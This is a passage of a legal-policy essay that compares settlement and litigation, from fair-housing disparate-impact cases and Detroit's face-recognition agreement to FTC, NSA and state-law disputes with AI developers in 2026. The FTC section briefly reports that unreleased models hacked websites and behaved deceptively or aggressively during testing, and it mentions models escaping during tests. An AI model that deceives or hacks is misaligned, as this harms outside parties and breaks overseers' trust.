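where R is again the value of a good precedent and A the harm of a bad one. If the groups had put p₁ at 20 percent and p₂ at 50 percent, with R at $10 million and A at $20 million, the delay would have been worth $9 million to them. These figures are invented, but they show why $308,000 could look cheap. If the later case is no better than the present one, the payment buys only a few more years of uncertainty.

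### Three attempts at one housing question

*Magner v. Gallagher* and *Mount Holly* concerned disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a policy can be unlawful if it harms one racial group much more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the disparity. By 2011 the federal appeals courts had long accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether the Act allowed them.

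In *Magner*, landlords in St. Paul, Minnesota, claimed that the city's strict enforcement of its housing code reduced the supply of cheap homes, which hurt black tenants most. The Eighth Circuit let the claim go ahead, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the city's appeal. The city withdrew the appeal in February 2012, less than three weeks before the argument. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fearful of Winning, City of St. Paul Drops Disparate Impact Case* (2012) reported that the city expected to win but had concluded that victory could badly weaken civil rights enforcement nationwide. PRRAC, a civil rights policy group, congratulated the city attorney, Sara Grewing, in *Good news from St. Paul, February 13, 2012* (2012), which reported that she had spoken of "collateral damage".

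The Court soon took up the question again in a case from Mount Holly, a New Jersey township that wanted to demolish a mostly black and Hispanic neighbourhood and replace it with more expensive housing. Residents sued, and the Third Circuit let their disparate impact claim proceed. The two sides settled in November 2013, three weeks before the Supreme Court was due to hear the case. The settlement included new homes for residents who wanted to stay.

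In the third case, Texas did not settle. A Dallas group, the Inclusive Communities Project, accused a state agency of steering tax credits for low-income housing towards black neighbourhoods. In June 2015 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion also made such claims harder to win. A plaintiff has to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and cities must remain free to pursue legitimate aims such as enforcing health and safety codes. The Dallas group lost the following year, when a trial judge found that it had not proved causation.

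### What the delay bought

The Court's membership did not change during either delay. The same nine justices who would have decided *Magner* in 2012 decided *Inclusive Communities* in 2015. The nine who would have heard Taxman's case were still on the Court in 2003, when they voted five to four to let the University of Michigan's law school consider race in order to admit a diverse class. The civil rights groups may have misjudged the Court and paid to avoid a ruling they could have accepted. Or a better case may have won over a wavering justice.

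There is some evidence that the facts mattered. Justice Samuel Alito began his dissent in *Inclusive Communities* with St. Paul's rat-infested housing, to show where the doctrine could lead. That argument would have been stronger if the landlords had been parties to the case. The delay also gave the housing department time to formally adopt disparate impact in a 2013 regulation, though Kennedy relied mainly on the statute and its history.

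The settlements also differed in which side benefited from the appeals court rulings they left in place. When St. Paul and Mount Holly dropped their appeals, they preserved decisions that civil rights groups liked. In Piscataway, the groups accepted an unfavorable ruling that covered three states to avoid the risk of a nationwide defeat.

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims in housing cases. A tenant who thinks an algorithm unfairly screened them out, for example, can sue without proving that anyone intended it. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, so the government now does much less to enforce a doctrine it once worked to protect. Affirmative action has fared worse. The Supreme Court ended it in university admissions in 2023. The Court's 1979 and 1987 decisions still let employers use limited plans to correct racial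 or sexual imbalances, but few lawyers would now advise relying on them. In October 2026 a judge in Maryland refused to block an order making government contractors disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The Piscataway settlement therefore helped protect affirmative action only for a generation.

### The criticism of the *Magner* bargain

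Concern for civil rights was only one reason St. Paul withdrew. Fredrick Newell, a local businessman, had sued the city as a whistleblower on behalf of the federal government. As Judge James Loken recounted, Newell alleged that from 2003 through 2009 the city obtained federal housing grants by falsely certifying that it followed rules on jobs and training for poor residents. The Justice Department could have taken over the suit. Instead Thomas Perez, who ran its civil rights division, arranged for the department to stay out if the city dropped *Magner*.

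Newell continued the suit alone, and the courts dismissed it because the facts behind it were already public, according to Midpage's summary, *United States ex rel. Newell v. City of St. Paul*. The rule behind the dismissal restricts whistleblowers but would not have stopped the government from bringing the same claim. The housing department's audit had found violations, which the city resolved through a compliance agreement.

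House Republicans investigated, and in May 2013 they held a hearing titled *DOJ's Quid Pro Quo with St. Paul*. In a letter quoted by Legal Newsline, they accused Perez of bargaining away a valid fraud case "to shield a questionable legal theory from Supreme Court scrutiny". Perez's defenders replied that experienced government lawyers had thought Newell's case weak. The case may have been weak, since failing to follow grant rules is not necessarily fraud. But if so, the department could have declined it openly for that reason, without asking for anything in return.

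The Piscataway donors spent their own money, whereas Perez traded away a claim that belonged to taxpayers, and Newell, who had brought it, had no say. An agency could make a similar offer to an AI developer by proposing to drop an unrelated investigation if the developer withdrew a lawsuit. The developer might be tempted, but the deal could look corrupt to a later Congress, and the public would lose both the investigation and the ruling.

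### An agreement that did more than a judgment could

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had wrongly matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. Police had then shown a set of photos to a shop employee who had not seen the theft, and the employee picked Williams. He sued in 2021, represented by the ACLU and the University of Michigan's law school, and settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

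The rest of the agreement protects other people. Its text, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), commits the police to these rules:

- Officers may search only for suspects in violent crimes or serious home invasions, and only with still images.
- A match is a lead, not an identification. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve it.
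- Officers may not put someone in a photo lineup because of a match alone. They need independent evidence first, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person.
- A match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the match, covering defects in the image and any editing.

Some of these rules already existed, but the restrictions on lineups address what went wrong for Williams. The city also agreed to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a match had led to an arrest or a warrant. If police had no evidence beyond the match and a lineup, they must tell the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors can then pass the information to defence lawyers. Officers must also learn that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often.

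The city did not admit liability. For four years it may not weaken the new protections, and it must send any proposed changes to the ACLU. The judge kept the power to enforce the agreement over the same period, which ends in June 2028. The agreement would have become void if she had refused to keep that power.

Williams could hardly have obtained all this by winning in court. A judgment would have decided whether the police had violated his rights and how much they owed him. To get an order changing police practice, he would have had to show that they were likely to arrest him wrongly again. The Supreme Court set that requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), when it denied an injunction against chokeholds to a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop. A court would have been even less likely to order an audit of other people's cases.

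Porcha Woodruff took a similar case to judgment and lost. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition software matched her and the victim picked her from a photo lineup. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the officer because Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that the city had offered to settle and that Woodruff would appeal. Any police force in the country can cite Levy's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court, 2025) to argue that the Constitution allows arrests on this kind of evidence alone, although the Williams agreement now forbids Detroit's police to make them.

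### Whether Detroit kept its word

The police ran 102 face recognition searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). BridgeDetroit, a local news site, gives 28 for 2024 and nine for 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The police credit the stricter rules for the drop. Their *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (Detroit Police Department, 2025) listed no searches in breach of policy in 2025 up to 17 August.

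This evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The police count their own violations, and a fall in searches does not show that officers handled the remaining ones properly. The settlement probably did not cause the whole fall. Detroit was already tightening its procedures after Woodruff sued in 2023, and the forms attached to the agreement carry a revision date of December 2023. The police told BridgeDetroit that they had completed the audit but did not supply its findings, and they keep no figures on how often a match leads to an arrest or conviction. They say their reports include the searches they send to the state police, but when BridgeDetroit asked the state for its own count, the state quoted a price of $1,000.

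The agreement has at least survived a change of police chief. James White held the post when the city signed it, and by April 2025 his successor, Todd Bettison, was presenting the policy to the city's police commissioners as the strongest in the country for civil liberties.

### How the Rytr order came undone

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive people. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled without admitting liability. The December 2024 consent order barred it from offering a review-writing service and, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against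 AI Writing Tool Provider*, required it to keep records and report on its compliance.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, and a month later Ferguson became chairman. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and try to cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC cancelled Rytr's order, the first it had cancelled under the plan, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* noted.

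The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had never described a violation. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. That comparison is somewhat too favorable to Rytr, whose tool could write detailed reviews of things its user had never bought, but the lack of even one published fake review was a real weakness in the case.

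The procedure was easier than cancelling the Detroit agreement would be. An FTC consent order resembles a consent decree, but it is issued by the agency, not a judge, and the agency can reopen it whenever it decides "the public interest" requires it. If the company objects, the FTC must explain the proposed change and allow 30 days for a reply. Rytr was glad to be free of the order and waived this right, and the consumers the order was supposed to protect had no say in the decision.

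In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies such as the FTC at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. Agency settlements will probably become less durable, because a new president can now replace the people who approved them. Rytr benefited from a change of government, but a developer that settled on good terms could lose them in the same way.

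### Law firms and universities that settled or sued

In 2025 and 2026, several institutions under pressure from the same administration made opposite choices. In early 2025 President Trump signed orders against law firms associated with his political opponents. The orders took away lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. All four won in the trial court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

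Nine other firms made deals, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported. Only Paul Weiss was under an order at the time, according to *Targeting of law firms and lawyers under the second Trump administration*, and the other eight settled to avoid one. Many of their lawyers resigned in protest, and some joined firms that had sued, according to The Spokesman-Review's *American Bar Association sues Trump administration over law firm sanctions*.

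Columbia University lost about $400 million in federal grants in March 2025, when the administration accused it of failing to protect Jewish students. That July, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor for three years, and it recovered most of the grants. Harvard refused similar demands, lost more than $2 billion in grants, and sued. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs held that the government had retaliated against Harvard for its speech, and the government appealed.

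| Party | Pressure | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | Executive order | Promised $40 million of free work | Trump withdrew the order; a Justice Department subpoena in 2026 |
| Eight other firms | Threat of an order | Promised $900 million of free work | No orders; the same subpoenas |
| Four firms that sued | Executive orders | Litigation | Four wins at trial level; government appeals; the same subpoenas |
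| Columbia | About $400 million in grants cancelled | Paid $221 million and accepted a monitor | Most grants restored |
| Harvard | More than $2 billion in grants cut | Litigation | A win at trial level; a government appeal; a demand from Trump for $1 billion |

The firms that sued came close to a final victory. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind, and that the court let it continue. The panel that heard the case on 14 May included Judge Neomi Rao, who later ruled against Anthropic. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government's best hope was to revive the orders' security clearance provisions. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins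 Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, wrote for a group whose brief described the orders as punishment for the firms' past clients and volunteer work.

The firms that settled still faced pressure from the government. The American Bar Association had sued over the orders and asked for White House records about Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals without holding a government post. The Justice Department tried to block that request and then demanded the same material from the firms, as University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign* (2026) explains. Court papers later showed that the department had subpoenaed 14 firms and wanted all their leaders to testify, according to the university's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. Firms that had sued also received subpoenas, but those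 that had settled had more reason to worry about resisting. Some feared a new executive order, according to a New York Times report quoted by Masnick, Cushing and Bode in *executive orders*.

The deals also left much to argue about. Kirkland & Ellis had promised $125 million of free work, though not all of it had to go to the government. A lawyer for the firm said it had given the administration nearly $12 million of that work, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* reported that Trump had tried and failed to get a major firm to help defend his Washington building projects for free. When Cadwalader, one of the firms with a deal, merged with Hogan Lovells, the new firm said that Cadwalader's promises did not bind it. Democratic congressman Jamie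 Raskin said that firms with deals could expect subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee in 2027, according to Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026).

The groups that sued and settled faced different circumstances, so their results don't show that suing works better. Eight of the nine firms that settled never faced an order, so we don't know how one would have affected them. The firms also chose their own strategies. Susman Godfrey only does litigation, while several of the others depended on corporate clients who might have left because they needed government approval for their mergers. Harvard's endowment was more than three times as large as Columbia's, so it could better afford to lose grants while it waited for a judge.

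Four court victories made further orders less attractive to the White House, and this protected the firms that had settled as well as those that had sued. The legal commentator David Lat argued in mid-2026 that the firms with deals had not fared badly. But he also found that large firms were mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. Comparing only how the firms fared leaves out the harm to people who needed their help.

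The comparison is more useful for judging terms than strategy. Trump announced most of the law firm deals on social media, and they relied on vague promises about future work. Columbia had a published agreement with a set payment, a monitor and an end date, which gave it firmer grounds for refusing new demands.

### A drafting list

These cases suggest seven terms that a developer should ask for when it settles with a government.

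| Term | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publish the whole text, except genuine secrets | Others can copy the terms and notice a breach |
| Court enforcement | The agreement is void unless the judge keeps the power to enforce it | Detroit cannot drop its policy when its leaders change |
| Duration | A fixed period that runs past the next election | Rytr's order lasted a year |
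| No admission | Neither side concedes whether the agency had the power it used | The developer and its competitors can still contest the question |
| Earlier rulings | Neither side will ask a court to cancel them | Other people may rely on them |
| Equal treatment | The agency will offer any competitor the same terms for the same duties | A deal with one company otherwise becomes a weapon against the rest |
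| Reopening | Only named events, such as a new statute, allow changes, and only after notice | "The public interest" can mean whatever the agency wants |

A court can enforce a settlement only if someone has filed a case. No judge supervised Anthropic's June agreement with the Commerce Department because Anthropic had not sued. A developer that wants a judge involved can negotiate first and then file its complaint and the settlement on the same day, as parties to consent decrees often do. The government may refuse, but asking costs much less than a contested lawsuit.

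Settling without an admission can make the agreement easier to cancel. Detroit and Rytr both settled this way, and because no court had found that Rytr broke the law, it was easier for the FTC to cancel the order by deciding that there had never been a violation. The developer can reduce this problem by having the agreement record the agreed facts while leaving the legal question open. In an export dispute, for example, the agreement could describe exactly what users can and cannot obtain from a model without the developer conceding that access is an export.

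Requiring equal treatment can also weaken the terms, because the Pentagon may concede less if it must offer every supplier whatever it gives the first one. A developer with unusual bargaining power might get better terms by negotiating alone. But a developer that expects to need allies, or that might be the next one excluded, has good reason to accept somewhat weaker terms that cover everyone. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to extend its terms to other companies, but that request did not oblige the Pentagon to do so.

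A developer that lost in the lower court may not want to preserve the ruling against it, but it gives up little by agreeing to, because under *Bonner Mall* a settlement usually doesn't justify vacating the ruling. An agency can't promise to ignore a new law, but it can agree to give notice and explain its reasons before it changes the terms. The settlement could name the events that would reopen it, such as a serious jailbreak or a new model that passes a stated level of capability, so that both sides know in advance when they will have to negotiate again.

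Few governments will accept all seven terms. Publication and a clause that leaves the legal question open help other developers the most and place little burden on an honest agency, so an agency that refuses both probably plans to use the deal as a precedent without having to defend it. Court enforcement matters most to the developer itself. If the government will not agree to it, the developer should value the deal as a promise that will last only while the officials who made it remain in office.

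## Applying the tests to disputes open in late 2026

In early December 2026, AI developers faced a federal inquiry into safety incidents, a reported request to stop some of their research, and a growing number of state laws. Each dispute raises the same six questions: what rule a court would make, what a win and a loss would be worth, how favorable the facts and the court are, how narrow the grounds for a ruling could be, whether a court would decide the question at all, and what a settlement could secure. Where a state is defending its own AI law, the state has to answer these questions.

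### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. During testing, several unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

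On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies have received similar demands, but the FTC has not named them. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes to its models' design.

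A company that wants to cancel or narrow one of these demands must first petition the FTC itself. It normally has 20 days, so the deadline for challenging the October document demands was 3 November unless the agency extended it. The commissioners decide the petition and usually publish it, which is a drawback for a company that doesn't want to discuss an incident publicly. If they deny the petition and the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district judge to enforce the demand.

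The judge decides very little at this stage. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to the inquiry. A judge can protect legal advice and trade secrets, and can cut back a request that would seriously disrupt the business, but will not decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI broke consumer protection law. In the formula for deciding whether to sue, q is therefore close to zero.

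If the FTC later files a complaint, the main question will be whether consumer protection law covers what a model does before anyone can buy it. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a website that let its users create checks without properly verifying who owned the bank accounts. The victims were the account holders, many of whom had never dealt with the company. That ruling would weaken an argument the developers could make, that the owner of a hacked website was not their customer.

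The FTC could instead accuse a developer of deception, for example for advertising its models as safer than its own tests showed. That claim would be much narrower because it would depend on one company's statements. A ruling on unfairness could create a general duty to test models safely, even for developers that had made no promises and had no incidents. If developers won on that point, internal testing would be outside the FTC's reach until Congress acted. Many people would consider that a bad result, since a model that escapes during a test can harm people outside the company as easily as one on sale.

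Another court may decide the question first. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A decision under state law would not bind a federal judge in an FTC case, but it could be persuasive. A developer that settles with the FTC would still have to deal with California, which would not be a party to the agreement.

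The FTC usually settles through a consent order. The company admits nothing and promises not to misrepresent its practices. In data security cases it also agrees to run a security programme, pay for an independent assessment every two years, report new incidents and keep records, often for 20 years. An order on AI safety would probably replace the security programme with rules for testing models and containing them during tests. The FTC publishes the proposed order and takes public comments for 30 days before making it final.

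The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid no penalty when it settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken the order. A developer should therefore refuse to settle on promises it might not be able to keep, such as a promise that no model will ever behave unexpectedly in a test.

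These orders also affect companies that never signed them. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that lawyers study FTC settlements much as they study court decisions, because the settlements show what the agency considers unlawful. A developer that accepts a complaint based on unfairness may therefore help set a rule for its competitors. If it has to settle, it should press for a complaint based on deception instead.

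A company can also challenge the order itself. LabMD, a small medical laboratory, contested the FTC's investigation and then its order to adopt a "reasonable" data security programme. The Eleventh Circuit overturned the order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce, but LabMD had gone out of business about four years earlier. A vague order to test models "safely" would have the same weakness, and Anthropic and OpenAI could survive a case as long as LabMD's.

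At this stage, Anthropic and OpenAI should bargain over the scope of the demands, comply with what remains and record their objections. They have little to gain from fighting over documents, and Anthropic would be doing so during a share sale. This conclusion is fairly secure. If the FTC files a complaint, it is much less clear whether they should settle or go to trial, because that depends on what the documents show and what the agency asks for. A narrow order with precise duties would be worth accepting, but one giving the FTC a veto over model design would be worth fighting. The FTC could later cancel an order, whether lenient or strict, as it did with Rytr's, so neither side should concede much to make an order permanent.

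The best argument for suing now is that the inquiry may be retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that the agency had probably issued it to punish the group's journalism. Anthropic has persuaded Judge Lin that other officials retaliated against it, and the company has told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which publicly rebuked Anthropic for "fraudulent" use of government systems a few days before the subpoenas.

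But OpenAI received a similar demand on the same day, and the FTC had real incidents to investigate. Anthropic's evidence of retaliation is therefore much weaker than the social media posts it used in California. If an internal message showed that the FTC had singled out Anthropic for its public statements, the company could ask a court to block the demand without first winning the argument over unreleased models.

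### The request to pause cryptography research

The companies' dispute with the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects American secrets, is harder to characterize. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

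On 2 December the NSA publicly cited the companies' discoveries when it urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

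The companies did not mention a request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A company that sued over the request would therefore first have to prove that the NSA had made it.

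Informal requests are hard to challenge because courts usually review decisions that have legal consequences, and a company can refuse a request. The main exception is coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent its lists to the police. He stopped selling the listed books, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done about the notices.

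Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1. The justices gave little weight to the commission's lack of formal power, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from officials. They held that Rhode Island had set up a system of censorship without the safeguards of a trial.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered executives of the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that, if the allegation was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power to coerce others into punishing its speech. The Court considered Vullo's authority over the insurers,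 her words, and how the insurers understood and reacted to them.

The National Rifle Association won a rule that is valuable to other speakers, but it gained little itself because the Second Circuit held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages. The court found that earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

A court hearing a case about the NSA's request would have to decide when a request from a security agency amounts to an order. The companies have some evidence of pressure. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic after it refused other demands, and the Commerce Department had used a letter to take Anthropic's models off the market. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), a June executive order also gave the NSA's director a say over when the government shares its classified assessments of AI models with their developers. VandeHei reports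 that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. An executive who knew all this might well interpret a polite request as a threat.

But none of it shows that an NSA official threatened anyone over cryptography. The companies also had their own good reasons to be careful, since publishing an attack on widely used encryption could help criminals. In their statement, they presented the restrictions as their own decision, and government lawyers would cite that statement against them if they later claimed that the NSA had forced them.

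The First Amendment argument is uncertain too. A mathematical paper is clearly speech, and encryption researchers won important rulings in the 1990s on publishing source code. Running a model to search for weaknesses looks more like conduct, especially if the company never intended to publish the results. The company would therefore have a stronger case against a request to withhold a paper than against a request to stop the search.

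Outsiders would find it even harder to get a ruling. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had disappeared sued officials who had pressed the platforms to remove misinformation. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. A cryptographer who wanted to read the companies' findings would have the same difficulty. Evidence about what the NSA feared would also probably be secret, like the evidence the AT&T customers needed in *Jewel*.

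A loss could do considerable harm. If a judge found that the NSA had only tried to persuade the companies, other agencies could copy its wording and expect to be safe from legal challenge. The narrowest useful ruling would be a declaration that the companies have no legal duty to pause, but the government could get the case dismissed by agreeing that they have none.

A company can get that answer without suing. It can write to the NSA that it understands the request to be voluntary and will decide for itself how long to comply. If the NSA agrees, the company has written confirmation that it may stop. If an official instead warns the company about contracts or export licences, it has the kind of evidence that was missing.

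The NSA has made bargains with researchers before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. Three years later a study group that included Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication, while remaining free to ignore its advice. Davida dissented, but some researchers took part. An agreement with the AI companies could work similarly, with a list of the research it covers, an expiry date and a deadline for the NSA to object to a paper. It should apply equally to Google and other developers.

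Such an agreement would be firmer than the White House Accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out that it creates no legally binding rules. Officials can still use it to pressure the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they must act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A company that makes a vague promise can face government pressure to keep it without getting anything enforceable in return.

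All of this strongly favours negotiation. The main objection is that if every developer negotiates, the government will gain the power to stop research without approval from Congress or a court. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he also calls the handling of the encryption discoveries "smart, proactive thinking". This fits a pattern that includes the White House's June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, which was the first of its kind according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

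This is a serious worry, but the cryptography request is a poor case for raising it. The work is dangerous, the evidence is secret and the companies have said they are cooperating. A developer pressed by the government to withhold an ordinary product would have a stronger case, because it could show lost sales and less of the evidence would be secret. This assessment would change if the NSA punished a company for continuing its research, or if the Commerce Department turned the request into a formal order.

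### State AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. His executive order suggested arguing that the laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal rules. It criticised Colorado's law in particular and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

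Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature had postponed the law to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April. xAI argued, among other things, that the law was vague and compelled it to express the state's views. The Justice Department joined about two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by allowing discrimination intended to increase diversity.

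In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. It still requires notice that a system is involved and an explanation if the decision goes against the person, who can ask for a human to review it.

California has been more willing to fight. In December 2025 xAI challenged a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would expose its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had not described in enough detail the secrets it would lose. But in 2025 another federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal statute protecting online platforms and the other because it violated free speech.

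Both states had to consider how a ruling would affect their other laws. California had learned this in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which challenged a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce those rules and paying about $345,000 of X's legal fees. The settlement left the Ninth Circuit's opinion in place, so any developer can now cite that opinion to challenge an AI disclosure law in nine western states.

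Colorado avoided that outcome. No appeals court decided whether a state can require developers to prevent unintentional discrimination, so Illinois or New York can still argue that it can. Because Colorado acted before a final judgment, it probably also avoided paying xAI's legal fees under *Lackey*. Losing the duty of care was serious for people whom an algorithm treats unfairly without breaking older civil rights laws. But the exception for diversity programmes was unusually vulnerable to a Justice Department challenge before a Supreme Court that had recently ended affirmative action in university admissions.

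On balance, Colorado was right to amend its law, though it might have kept more of it. It could have deleted the exception, made the duty more specific, and defended the rest, but legislators who already thought the law too burdensome had less reason to try. The strongest criticism is that Colorado gave the Task Force reason to expect quick results. The Justice Department has repeated disputes with states, and its next threat is more believable when a state gives way within weeks. This criticism would carry more weight if Colorado had been defending a strong law.

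California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a better law to defend. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. If the Task Force or a developer challenged it, the commerce argument would be weak, because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A president also cannot override a state law by executive order; only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can.

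The free speech argument would be a greater threat to SB 53 because of *X Corp.* California could answer that SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts about their own safety procedures, not their political opinions. The state could cite the hacked websites of 2026 to explain why the public needs those facts. Anthropic supported the bill in 2025, so a challenger would not have the whole industry behind it. A challenger that attacked the whole law would also have to meet the demanding test for facial challenges that kept NetChoice from getting a final ruling in *Moody*.

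A state should generally amend a law when the weak part is not essential to the law's purpose and losing on that part would endanger other laws. It should fight when the challenged provision is the main reason for the law and the other side's arguments would fail against a carefully written version. If California worried that a court might strike down one of SB 53's disclosure rules, it could narrow the wording before an appeals court ruled. It could also agree with a challenger on how the state will interpret an unclear provision. But California should not promise one company an exemption, since that company's competitors would have good reason to demand the same.

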